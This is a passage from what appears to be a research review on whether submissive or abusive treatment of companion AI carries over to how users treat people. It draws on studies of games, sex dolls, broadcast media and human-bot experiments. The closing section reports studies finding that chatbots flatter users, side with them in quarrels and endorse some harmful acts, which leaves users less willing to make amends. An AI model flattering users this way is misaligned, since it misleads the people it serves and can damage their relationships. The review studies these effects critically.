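Christopher Ferguson and Brent Donnellan reanalysed the data and concluded that the result was not robust. About 50 students played each game, and only some were boys, so an effect that appears only in boys who identify with the character rests on a small number of people. Gabbiadini's team defended their findings. The two sides also disagreed about whether Grand Theft Auto counts as a sexist game for every player, because players can roam freely and many may spend 25 minutes stealing cars without going near a prostitute. Companion research will face the same problem, because two men can use the same app for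 a month, one to dominate a character and the other to discuss football. Researchers therefore need to know what each user did.

To look for a lasting effect, Johannes Breuer and colleagues (2015) followed 824 German players aged 14 and over for three years. Neither the time they spent playing nor their favourite types of game predicted sexist beliefs. But the study measured belief in traditional gender roles rather than hostility to women, and a preference for action games does not show how sexist those games were. In their two-month trial, Kühn and colleagues assigned people to play Grand Theft Auto V and found no change in sexist attitudes, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one.

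In a 2022 meta-analysis, Ferguson and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.04 between sexualised content in games and sexism, which was not statistically significant. Burnay and colleagues reported larger associations the same year, but the two results are compatible because Burnay's team combined games with pornography and other media.

Companion AI might still affect how users treat other people. In most games, the player is usually concentrating on a mission and the women are a small part of what he is doing, whereas in a conversation with an AI girlfriend, how he treats her is the whole activity. Most games also reward skill, while a submissive companion rewards a user just for telling it what to do.

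### Sex dolls

*Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* cites a 2016 German survey of 2,000 people in which 9% of men and 2% of women had used a sex doll at some point. Those figures may well include cheap inflatable dolls, which have little in common with the realistic silicone ones that researchers study.

A realistic sex doll is the purest example of a companion that cannot leave or refuse. Critics therefore fear that owners will learn to see women as objects and sex as something they are owed, while defenders hope that dolls will satisfy men who might otherwise assault someone. In 2020, *Sex Doll Ownership* noted that there was still almost no research on how dolls affect their owners' attitudes and behaviour.

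Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022) made the first systematic comparison of men with and without sex dolls in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals*. They recruited 158 male owners of adult-like dolls from online forums and 135 men without dolls from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To measure willingness to commit sexual aggression, they asked the men to imagine themselves as the perpetrator in several scenarios of rape, assault and harassment. The men rated how aroused they would be, how much they would enjoy it and whether they would do the same. They also answered questions about beliefs common among sex offenders.

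| Measure | Owners | Non-owners | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to commit sexual aggression (1 to 7) | 1.74 | 1.82 | -0.08 |
| Seeing women as sex objects (1 to 5) | 2.12 | 1.89 | 0.33 |
| Sexual entitlement (1 to 5) | 2.10 | 1.95 | 0.33 |
| Seeing women as unknowable (1 to 5) | 2.88 | 2.63 | 0.30 |
| Seeing the world as dangerous (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.59 | -0.02 |

Sex doll owners were about as willing to commit sexual aggression as other men, but somewhat more likely to see women as objects, to feel entitled to sex and to regard women as impossible to understand or trust. These differences were at most about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and answers to the entitlement questions were not very consistent with one another.

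Harper and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that owners scored lower on willingness to commit sexual aggression, and suggest that dolls might protect against it. This result appears only after they adjust for all their other measures, including the beliefs on which owners scored worse. If dolls do harm by making men see women as objects, adjusting for that belief hides some of the harm. The unadjusted comparison, which shows no difference, better answers whether owners are more dangerous than other men. Neither comparison can show what effect owning a doll had on them.

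Differences in how the men were recruited make even the simple comparison doubtful. The forum advertisements told owners that the survey would examine whether society's beliefs about them were accurate, which gave them a reason to present themselves well that the men from Prolific didn't have. Most of the owners were American, while most of the Prolific men were British. Harper and colleagues also measured hostility towards women separately but removed it from the paper after reviewers complained that there were too many variables. They say that removing measures made no substantive difference to their results, but this one would have been especially useful for comparing dolls with AI girlfriends.

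Selection is a particularly obvious explanation for the owners' distrust of women. A fifth of them were separated or divorced, compared with 3% of the other men. In 2023, Lievesley and colleagues published interviews with nine male owners, which Sex and Psychology discusses. Many of the men had a history of poor or broken relationships that had led them to see women as difficult. If they remember correctly, their distrust began before they owned a doll.

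Comparing doll owners with each other may reveal more about companion AI than comparing them with other men. In a preregistered study, Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss surveyed 217 owners and compared the 104 who regarded their doll as a sex toy with the 113 who regarded it as a partner. The men with doll partners attributed more human qualities to their dolls and were moderately more hostile towards women. This fits the theory that behaviour carries over more from something that seems human, but not the idea that someone who sees a machine as a person will treat people better for it. However, men who already resent women may be more inclined to choose a doll as a partner. Desbuleux told PsyPost (2022) that the causal question remained open and that researchers needed to follow owners over time.

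Dolls can't talk, which limits how far any of this applies to AI. An owner has to imagine that his doll is willing or affectionate, while an AI companion tells him it is. It can also apologise, plead or praise him, so he can practise a whole quarrel with it and always win. But he can physically do things to a doll that he can only describe to a chatbot. Some owners value the control. *Human–Robot Interaction and Sexbots* (González-González, Gil-Iranzo and Paderewski-Rodríguez, 2020) describes a collector in a documentary who felt he could never control a real woman in the same way.

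Researchers could separate the effect of owning a sex doll from the traits buyers already had by questioning buyers between order and delivery, and again a year later. Men still waiting for their dolls would be a much better comparison group than men recruited on Prolific, because they have also chosen to buy one. The same method would work for companion apps if researchers first questioned users on the day they subscribed, before they had time to practise any behaviour on the companion.

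## When radio and television changed attitudes and norms

Radio and television have changed how whole communities behave, sometimes mainly through a soap opera. They provide some of the best evidence on whether people learn how to treat each other from fictional characters. But audiences usually know that their neighbours are following the same story, whereas most people talk to a companion AI alone.

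### Cultivation theory

In the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner proposed that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe that the real world resembles the one on screen, which researchers call cultivation. The best-known example is the "mean world effect". Abdallah and Jöckel describe it as heavy viewers' greater tendency to believe that the world is mean and dangerous, after watching programmes that exaggerate how common violence is.

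Cultivation can change what people believe without making them imitate what they see. Someone who watches crime dramas every night may become more afraid of burglars without becoming more likely to commit burglary. Similarly, a man with a submissive AI girlfriend might come to believe that most women forgive anything, even if he never becomes cruel.

Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, pooled 3,842 results from 406 samples and found an average effect of 0.107. Treated as a correlation, that is nearly twice the average that Drummond and colleagues found in long-term studies of video games. But the video game studies adjusted for how aggressive each child already was, while most cultivation research simply compares heavy and light viewers.

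That makes it hard to tell what causes the link. People who are afraid of crime may stay in and watch television, and people who are out of work may watch more and live in rougher areas. The average has stayed much the same for five decades, which Hermann and colleagues interpret as a sign of an enduring relationship, but these other explanations could have held for just as long.

The same researchers found a similar average for social media, 0.123 (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023, *Cultivation and social media*). It was higher for exposure to specific kinds of content and lower when researchers measured active use. Talking to a companion is very active use, which is a weak reason to expect less cultivation from it.

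### Soap operas and cable television

A new channel usually reaches some places years before others, so researchers can compare those places rather than comparing people who chose to watch with people who didn't. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) made this comparison for Globo, the network that made most of Brazil's soap operas. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under in 115 Globo soaps, 72% had no children and 21% had one. The average Brazilian woman had about six children in 1960 and between two and three by 2000.

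Women in areas with Globo's signal had fewer children. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the study's main finding that coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. The effect is about the same as that of 1.6 more years of schooling and accounts for about 7% of Brazil's overall decline in fertility.

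Several other findings suggest that the stories themselves mattered:

- Births did not start to fall until Globo arrived.
- A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect.
- The effect was stronger among women close in age to that year's heroines.
- In areas with Globo, the 20 most popular baby names included a current soap character's name 33% of the time, compared with 8.5% elsewhere.

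La Ferrara and colleagues also point out that Brazilian governments gave out broadcasting licences as political favours, so Globo probably did not choose places where families were already shrinking. Altogether, this is good evidence that fictional characters can influence a decision as private as how many children to have, even when nobody is running a campaign.

The evidence on attitudes to violence is weaker. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied 180 Indian villages over three years, during which 21 got cable television. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and less likely to prefer sons.

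Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results from the original data, but found that they depended heavily on how Jensen and Oster had measured attitudes. The survey asked women whether a husband beating his wife was acceptable in six situations, such as when she neglected the children or cooked badly. With cable, women accepted beating in 0.16 fewer situations on average. Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the questions, and without it the drop was 0.11 and no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. The share of women who rejected beating in all six situations did not change.

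The effect also depended on education. Women with some schooling accepted beating in 0.32 fewer situations. Those with none, who made up 54% of the sample, barely changed (0.06), perhaps partly because fewer of them watched television. Iversen and Palmer-Jones add that 21 villages are too few to detect modest effects reliably, so even the significant results may be false positives.

Kearney and Levine credited the American MTV reality series *16 and Pregnant* with reducing teenage births. Critics reproduced their numbers but doubted that, without the show, births would have followed the same trend in areas where MTV was popular and areas where it was not. The Brazilian study is less vulnerable to this objection because fertility was not already falling faster in the places Globo was about to reach.

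### Radio that changed behaviour more than beliefs

Random assignment helps separate the effect of broadcasts from existing trends. In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) gave solar-powered radios to randomly chosen women in rural Burkina Faso whose households had no radio. They also randomly chose eight of 16 local stations to broadcast a family planning campaign for two and a half years.

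Receiving a radio made women 5.3 percentage points more likely to use modern contraception in areas with the campaign. In areas where stations kept to their normal programmes, it made them 4.6 points less likely to use it, a fall of 14%. Women given radios in those areas did not want more children than before and were no more likely to believe myths about contraception.

Glennerster and colleagues suspect that social pressure caused the fall. Men hosted 83% of peak airtime on the ordinary stations, and listeners called in to condemn contraception, which most local women did not use. The fall was largest, at 8.7 points, among women who had wanted no more children but were not using contraception at the start. This fits that explanation, because these women had the most to gain from ignoring their neighbours' opinions, but the experiment did not test it directly. Women given radios in these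 areas also expressed slightly more conservative views about gender, although that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

The campaign worked mainly by correcting false beliefs. The share of women who believed that modern contraception causes sterility fell from 26% to 17%, while their views on gender and the number of children they wanted stayed the same. The campaign also replaced some debates and call-in shows, which may have helped. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015) point out in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media* that the effect of a medium includes the effect of whatever it replaces. A submissive companion might do some good if a man uses it instead of visiting a misogynistic forum, and harm if he uses it instead of seeing friends.

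In Rwanda, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck found a similar gap between behaviour and belief. Ten years after the 1994 genocide, which radio had helped to incite, a charity produced a radio soap opera about two villages that fight over land and government favours. A young couple from opposite sides defy their leaders and start a coalition for peace. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* compared people who listened to it for a year with people who listened to a soap opera about health. The first group changed their perceptions of what other Rwandans do and should do about matters such as intermarriage and trust. They also became more willing to disagree openly and to cooperate, but their personal beliefs hardly changed.

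Rwandans usually listen to the radio in groups, so Paluck's listeners also saw their neighbours hearing the same message. Her comparison cannot show whether the story would have worked on someone listening alone.

### Listening alone and listening together

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tried to separate the two in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican village of about 2,500 people. With UNESCO, he produced a 57-minute audio soap opera about a young couple whose marriage is happy at first, but the husband gradually becomes violent. The script presented rejecting violence as the village's own view, with lines to the effect that the people of Quialana believe it is wrong to beat women.

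The village had a loudspeaker on the town hall, but hills blocked the sound from reaching some homes. Arias used this to create four groups:

1. Within reach of the loudspeaker, he invited randomly chosen households to hear the broadcast together at a community meeting (96 people surveyed).
2. Their neighbours could hear the same broadcast from home (82 people).
3. Out of reach, randomly chosen households received the programme on a CD. The staff who delivered it hinted that nobody else had a copy (59 people).
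4. The remaining households out of reach received nothing (103 people).

Over the following days, he surveyed all four groups. The table compares the first three with the group that received nothing. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Meeting | Loudspeaker | Private CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says violence against women happens in the village (standard deviations) | 0.29 | 0.42* | -0.10 |
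| Thinks the community sees it as a serious problem (standard deviations) | 0.63* | 0.43* | -0.14 |
| Expects the next generation of men to be less violent (standard deviations) | -0.23 | -0.20 | 0.17 |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife (percentage points) | 14* | 10 | -4 |
| Signed a petition for a women's support group (percentage points) | 16* | 1 | -3 |

The private CD had no detectable effect, although every household that received one played it. The public broadcast changed what people thought their neighbours believed, and those invited to the meeting were also more willing to act. Only about a quarter of the invited households attended, but people learned from the invitation itself that others would be listening.

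The experiment has serious limits. Arias randomised the invitations and the CDs but not which homes could hear the loudspeaker, so the public and private groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment took place in one village and tested less than an hour of drama. With only 59 people in the CD group, the results can't rule out a benefit of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than most of the disputed effects of video games. The first question is also a poor measure of private attitudes, since someone can say that violence happens without thinking it wrong. Arias accepts that the public broadcast may have changed only what people were willing to say, but argues that this is still a change in the norm.

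In a Nigerian trial of MTV Shuga, a television drama about HIV with a storyline about domestic violence, persuading people individually seems, by contrast, to have been enough. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues showed young people either Shuga or an unrelated series, and months later the men who had seen Shuga were less accepting of domestic violence. The researchers also varied whom viewers watched with and whether they learned what their peers thought, but neither made a significant difference to the main results, which were about HIV. Glennerster and colleagues note that participants watched at screening sites, so the trial did not test people who watched alone at home.

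### Why public messages can have more influence

Arias explains his results by common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Gonzalez-Torres (2022) suggests in *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* that this may make local broadcasts especially influential. In Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr's (2023) account, people want to act on their own values but also to fit in, so they give extra weight to public information, which helps them predict what others will do.

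A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference between private and public messages. Let P be how acceptable a man finds shouting at a girlfriend, and N how acceptable he thinks other people find it, both from 0 to 10. If fitting in counts for 60% of his decision, his behaviour depends on 0.4P + 0.6N. A private message that lowers P by one point lowers the total by 0.4. If the message is public and he expects it to have changed everyone else's view by the same amount, N also falls by one point, and the total falls by 1. If the message lowers N by one point but leaves his own view unchanged, the total falls by 0.6. This last case resembles what happened in Rwanda.

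### Companions used in private and chats shared in public

On this account, a companion used alone should have less influence than a broadcast with the same content. A man whose AI girlfriend apologises for every insult has no reason to think his friends have had the same experience, so his belief about how they think he should treat women stays the same. If Arias's result applies to companions, private use might not change much.

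But unlike a CD, a companion responds to its users personally, and they use it for months. It could also change N without common knowledge if the user treats its behaviour as evidence of what women accept, as cultivation theory would predict. In Burkina Faso, the campaign changed women's factual beliefs more easily than their values. A companion might likewise give a man false beliefs about what women put up with more easily than it could make him dislike women.

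Some users make their companion chats public by posting them on Reddit. Someone who posts a cruel exchange and gets laughs learns that others find it acceptable, and so does everyone who reads the replies. Users who never post may get the same impression from the product, since Chub AI's content policy implies that other people abuse its bots.

Public sharing can also spread disapproval. Most people on the Replika forum thought it wrong to berate the chatbots, so a man who berated his might have learned there that this was unusual. Members can also agree that insulting a chatbot is harmless because they see it as different from insulting a woman, which they think does harm. And forums attract enthusiasts, whose opinions may have little influence on what a user expects from his colleagues or his girlfriend's friends.

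Researchers should therefore ask users whether they think it is acceptable to shout at a partner, and what percentage of other people they think would agree. Only the second answer can be checked for accuracy, by surveying those other people. If a companion has changed only a man's estimate of what others accept, telling him the real figure might correct it, and so might the first woman who objects. If he has come to think that shouting is acceptable, neither is likely to be enough. A group of friends who have all come to accept it would be the hardest to correct, because each of them would be right about what the others think.

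## Experiments on carryover from AI to people

Research on games, pornography and broadcasting provides only indirect evidence of how companion AI might affect its users. A few teams have tested carryover more directly, by having people interact with an AI and then observing how they treat a person. Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and none used a companion the participants already knew.

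### Harsher judgements after working with AI

In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) gave participants two and a half minutes to work with a partner on a funny caption for a photo. They told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, called Alex. The partner was always GPT-4, instructed to write more like a person when it played Alex. Participants then rated a caption by a stranger called Taylor, "Im bearly full!", from 1 to 10.

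Participants who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings (d = 0.24). A second study repeated the result, with d = 0.24 for a rating that Taylor would see and 0.21 for one that only the researchers would see. The lower private rating suggests that people actually thought less of the caption, and weren't just being less tactful. The two preregistered studies had 1,261 participants. The main analysis of the second study excluded nearly a third of its participants because they had failed a comprehension check, but including them gave much the same result.

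People were more demanding towards the AI than towards Alex and treated it more like a tool, though they were no less polite. Similarly, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people behave less generously and with less moral concern towards artificial agents than towards humans.

Tey and colleagues think this demanding attitude spilled over into how people judged Taylor. But they randomly assigned the partner's label, not the attitude, so the label could have lowered the ratings in some other way. People who had just been joking with Alex may have felt friendlier towards other participants, including Taylor. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether the AI made people harsher or human company made them kinder. If the result came only from human company making people kinder, an evening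 with an AI girlfriend would do harm only when it replaced an evening with friends.

Compliance is an unlikely explanation for the result, because the same model played both partners. The experiment also collected only one rating of one joke, right after the conversation.

### Cooperation after playing with a bot

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two larger preregistered experiments with 4,171 American adults in total. Participants first played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a simple program, which they believed to be either a bot or a person. They then played ten rounds with a new partner, who was another participant.

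The program followed one of four strategies: it cooperated in every round, defected in every round, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

People who had played with a bot cooperated less with the new person, whichever strategy the bot had used. Harrell and Traeger report odds ratios for cooperating of 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. For someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time, those ratios mean cooperating about 32% and 43% of the time.

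The figure from the second experiment is more trustworthy. In the first, people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was fake too, which would be a reason to cooperate less. Each participant was also paired with someone who had just had the same kind of first partner, so two people who had both played with an uncooperative bot could discourage each other further. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of their first partner, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. Participants also reported less empathy for a bot than for a supposed person, which accounted for part of the drop in cooperation.

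The bot that always cooperated is the closest these experiments came to testing unconditional compliance. It kept cooperating even if a participant cheated it ten times in a row. The table shows how two of the strategies affected cooperation with the next person, as odds ratios relative to the partner that chose at random. The ratios apply to both bots and supposed humans, because the effect of a strategy did not differ significantly between them.

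| First partner's strategy | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.11 | 1.93 |

Participants exploited the always-cooperating bot more than they exploited a supposed person who behaved the same way. But those who had an always-cooperating partner treated the next person better than those whose partner had chosen at random. A partner that always defected had the opposite effect, and cooperation with the next person fell as the rounds went on. People seem to have copied their partner more than they learned to take advantage of others.

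However, a partner that chooses at random defects half the time, so it is a weak baseline. Comparing the always-cooperating partner with tit-for-tat is more useful for companion design, because the two differ only in whether cheating has a consequence. Tit-for-tat did better in both experiments. In the second, its benefit lasted until about the fifth round with the new person, compared with the third for the always-cooperating partner. This is only weak evidence that a companion with limits would be better for its users than one without, because the confidence intervals for the two strategies overlap a great deal in the second experiment.

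The statistical analysis may also hide the effect that critics of companions worry about. Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how often each participant had cooperated with the first partner. If someone got used to cheating a bot and then cheated a person out of habit, this adjustment would remove some of the habit's effect. Adjusting for a boy's friends can remove part of the effect of violent games in the same way. The bot was also limited: it made choices and was shown as a picture of a robot, but participants could not talk to it, insult it or hear it apologise.

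A newer experiment, reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), found no carryover. Each group had three people and a bot labelled as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The bot put in everything, put in nothing or matched the group's previous average. Participants then played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a member of their group. Neither the bot's label nor its strategy significantly affected whether they cooperated.

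This does not contradict Harrell and Traeger. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell that one member always gave everything or take advantage of that member in particular. With 236 participants, the single round at the end could reliably detect only differences between the labels of about 18 percentage points or more, but Harrell and Traeger's second experiment implies a difference of about seven points.

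### Unfair AI and humanlike AI

In four experiments with 2,425 people, reported in *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), either an AI or a person gave participants an unfair share of money or work. Participants could then give up some of their own reward to punish a different person who had behaved selfishly. Those treated unfairly by an AI were less willing to do this than those treated unfairly by a person.

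In the first experiment, 12% of participants whom an AI had treated unfairly chose to punish, compared with 19% of those whom a person had treated unfairly. In the last experiment, which had 1,004 participants and used real rewards, the figures were 64% and 77%. Punishment rates were probably much higher in the later experiments because they added a player who had behaved fairly, so participants were also choosing whom to reward. The gap was about ten points both a year before ChatGPT's release and a year after it, so it probably isn't due to unfamiliarity with AI.

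Zhang, Kyung and colleagues explain that people blame an AI less for unfairness, and so feel less need to punish unfairness in others. But as Harrell and Traeger point out, no participants met a fair AI. The comparison also left out people whom nobody had treated unfairly, so unfair treatment by a human may have made people more eager to punish, rather than unfair treatment by an AI making them indifferent. An AI that cheats its user is also nearly the opposite of a compliant companion. The closest parallel is a possessive companion that guilt-trips its user, who might then put up with more guilt-tripping from people.

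Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested whether AI that seems to have emotions makes real people seem less human. They reasoned that people who see an emotional machine as somewhat like a person begin to put the two in the same category, and that the machine lowers their idea of what people are like because it still seems less human than a person. In five preregistered studies, participants watched a video of an AI system or read about one, then answered questions about other people or made a choice that affected them. The table shows three of the studies.

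| Participants | More emotional AI | Less emotional AI | Outcome | More emotional | Less emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Robot dancing | The same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 280 | Article on AI that understands emotions | Article on AI that misreads emotions | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
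| 331 | Virtual assistant that adapts to customers' moods | Virtual assistant that summarises customers' details | Gave a $0.25 bonus to a fund for customer service staff's mental health | 37% | 50% |

The harsh working conditions included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing them in tiny capsule rooms. In another study, Kim and McGill described a therapy program that responds to emotions and a medical program that makes clever diagnoses. Only the therapy program lowered people's view of humanity. The effect reversed when a robot had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision. In that case, people who saw the robot dance rated humans as more human than did people who saw it do parkour. Kim and McGill think such an extreme robot no longer seemed to belong in the same category as people, which made people seem more human by contrast.

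Some of these results may have other explanations. Participants who read the article about AI that misreads emotions also read that machines lack genuine human empathy, which might have raised their opinion of people. Someone who has just read about an assistant that handles customers' moods might think the human staff have an easier job and need less help. Several of the main results also only just reached statistical significance, so it would be worth having another team repeat them. Participants also never interacted with the AI they were judging.

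If Kim and McGill are right, an emotionally expressive companion could do just as much harm if it refused all abuse as if it always complied. But this conflicts with Harrell and Traeger's finding about empathy, which suggests that people should treat others better after dealing with an AI they can feel for. Both teams could be right, since observing an emotional machine is different from having a relationship with one. Only an experiment with real companion AIs could show which effect is larger.

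### Evidence that people keep AI and humans apart

The best-known finding of no carryover comes from *Thank You, Siri* (Burton and Gaskin, 2019), which surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital voice assistants. The two had no detectable relationship, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Yelling at Siri or Alexa doesn’t make you a jerk* (2019). Some of the people angriest with Siri were among those who described themselves as kindest to children and pets.

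Burton and Gaskin had expected the opposite. Burton's explanation is that people know a device will stay cheerful however they treat it, while a person will get angry. On this view, compliance protects other people because it keeps users aware that they are not dealing with a person. This is a reason to doubt that compliance teaches bad habits, but it should apply less to a companion that cries when insulted and then forgives the user.

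The study is limited because it was not an experiment, all the participants were college students, and it relied partly on their reports of their own manners. With a sample of 274, it also had only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12, roughly the size of the effect that Tey and colleagues found.

The null result is also surprising. Even without carryover, people who are curt by nature should be curt with both Siri and their friends, which would produce a positive correlation. Either people separate how they treat Siri from how they treat friends much more sharply than most theories assume, or the measures were too crude to detect even ordinary differences in personality. If the measures were too crude, the study is much less reassuring.

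Burton and Gaskin expected different results with children or with more lifelike machines, according to *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), published by their university, BYU. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues studied 22 children aged five to ten in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021). An animated character on a tablet, secretly controlled by a researcher, taught the children that they could say "bungo" to speed it up if it began to speak very slowly. The children then talked to a second character, a parent and a researcher they had just met, who all occasionally slowed their speech in the same way. Parents tried slowing their speech again at home.

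| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The children learned a command from a machine and used it on people, but they were selective. They said it matter-of-factly to the second character. Most treated it as a joke with their parents, and one girl laughed and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" Most waited politely for the researcher to finish the slow sentence.

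Hiniker and colleagues had no control group and taught children a nonsense word in a single session. The word, "bungo", isn't rude, so the study cannot show whether children would be as selective with rudeness. The parents also imitated the machine's odd behaviour, which gave the children a strong cue to respond as they had to the machine. Children wouldn't get that cue from a parent who simply forgot to answer a question.

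Children were more careful with a stranger than with a parent. If adults are similar, a habit learned from a companion would appear mostly with partners and family. Tey's and Harrell's teams tested only how people treated strangers, so they might have missed most of the carryover.

### Abuse tolerance remains untested

The experiment in *How Human is AI?* comes closest to testing abuse. American supervisors blamed or praised ChatGPT, then emailed a subordinate who had forgotten to test a product before its release. On a five-point scale of hostility, the emails averaged 2.08 after blame and 1.21 after praise, a difference of about d = 0.8. This is more than three times the effect on ratings of Taylor's caption.

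Such a large effect from a few minutes of typing calls for caution, because the analysis covered only 151 emails across four groups. Of the other two groups, one had stayed neutral toward ChatGPT and one had expressed anger at it. The paper reports no significant difference between either of them and the group that blamed ChatGPT. If being harsh to an AI makes people harsh to other people, the angry group should also have written worse emails than the neutral one. The tasks were also very similar. People who had just told ChatGPT to be ashamed of its work then had to tell an employee about a mistake, so they may have reused their phrasing without becoming more hostile in general.

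More importantly, the experiment varied how the users behaved, while ChatGPT responded as it normally would. So it can't show whether users would have treated Jamie better if ChatGPT had objected to the blame or ended the conversation. No published experiment appears to have compared an AI that puts up with insults or coercion with one that doesn't, and then measured how each one's users treat other people. Experiments on flattering advice instead vary how much a chatbot agrees with its users.

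Two studies from September 2026 come close to this question but don't test it. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran scripted conversations, with no real users, in which the user became steadily more abusive towards eight AI systems. By the end, the systems had refused outright to continue in 62 of 384 conversations, or 16%. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines users' hostility towards 25 deployed models, but not how those users treat other people afterwards.

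Researchers could adapt Harrell and Traeger's game to fill the gap. They could randomly assign participants to a bot that accepts whatever they write or one that stops playing after repeated insults, and let them exchange messages with it between rounds. Participants would then play with a person, and the researchers could measure how often they cooperated and what they wrote. Some participants would be abusive without being told to, and because they would have chosen to be, the experiment could also detect any effect of self-perception. The human partner should sometimes be the participant's own girlfriend, boyfriend or friend, since these are the people most likely to be affected.

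## Studies of companion users and of flattering chatbots

Although abuse tolerance remains untested, several experiments have tested agreement, a form of compliance that ordinary chatbots share with companions.

### Flattering advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) produced the strongest causal evidence so far in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. Their preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, three versions of Meta's Llama, two Mistral models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, so the results describe the chatbots of 2025.

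| What the models responded to | How often people endorsed the action | How often models did, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | About 48 points more |
| 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the top comment blamed the poster | 0%, by design | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | No comparison | 47% |

The general requests are the most informative, because people and models answered the same questions. Cheng and colleagues write "48% higher", apparently meaning 48 percentage points. The other two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. On the Reddit posts, the models only had to say whether the poster was at fault, so random answers would have sided with the poster about as often. The 47% figure excludes replies that took no clear stance, which were most of the replies. With those included, a typical model explicitly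 endorsed about one harmful act in ten.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants told a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

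Everyone then rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The table shows how people who received flattering replies differed from the rest, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | -1.45 |
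| Imagined dispute, adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | -1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | -0.49 |

The live chats are the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. Calculated from the published confidence intervals, the effects were roughly d = 0.6 on users' belief that they were in the right and d = 0.26 on their intention to make amends. A chatbot that takes someone's side apparently changes their view of the quarrel more than what they intend to do about it.

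Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor the label "AI" significantly changed these effects. If validation can make people less willing to apologise whether or not the adviser seems human, a plain assistant could damage a friendship as much as an AI girlfriend could. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the effects. Participants still rated them as better advice and were about 13% more inclined to use the flattering chatbot again.

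The biggest weakness is that one chatbot approved of the user and the other disapproved, so the difference in results could mean that approval made people stubborn, that disapproval made them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as agreement. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case a chatbot instructed to condemn them was also giving bad advice.

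The experiments also measured intentions, immediately after one conversation. Many people who mean to apologise never do, and some who leave an argument angry apologise the next day. The closest measure of behaviour was the message that participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. That difference is large, but apologising to an imaginary person is easy. A better test would be to ask the real friend or sister a few weeks later whether the participant had apologised.

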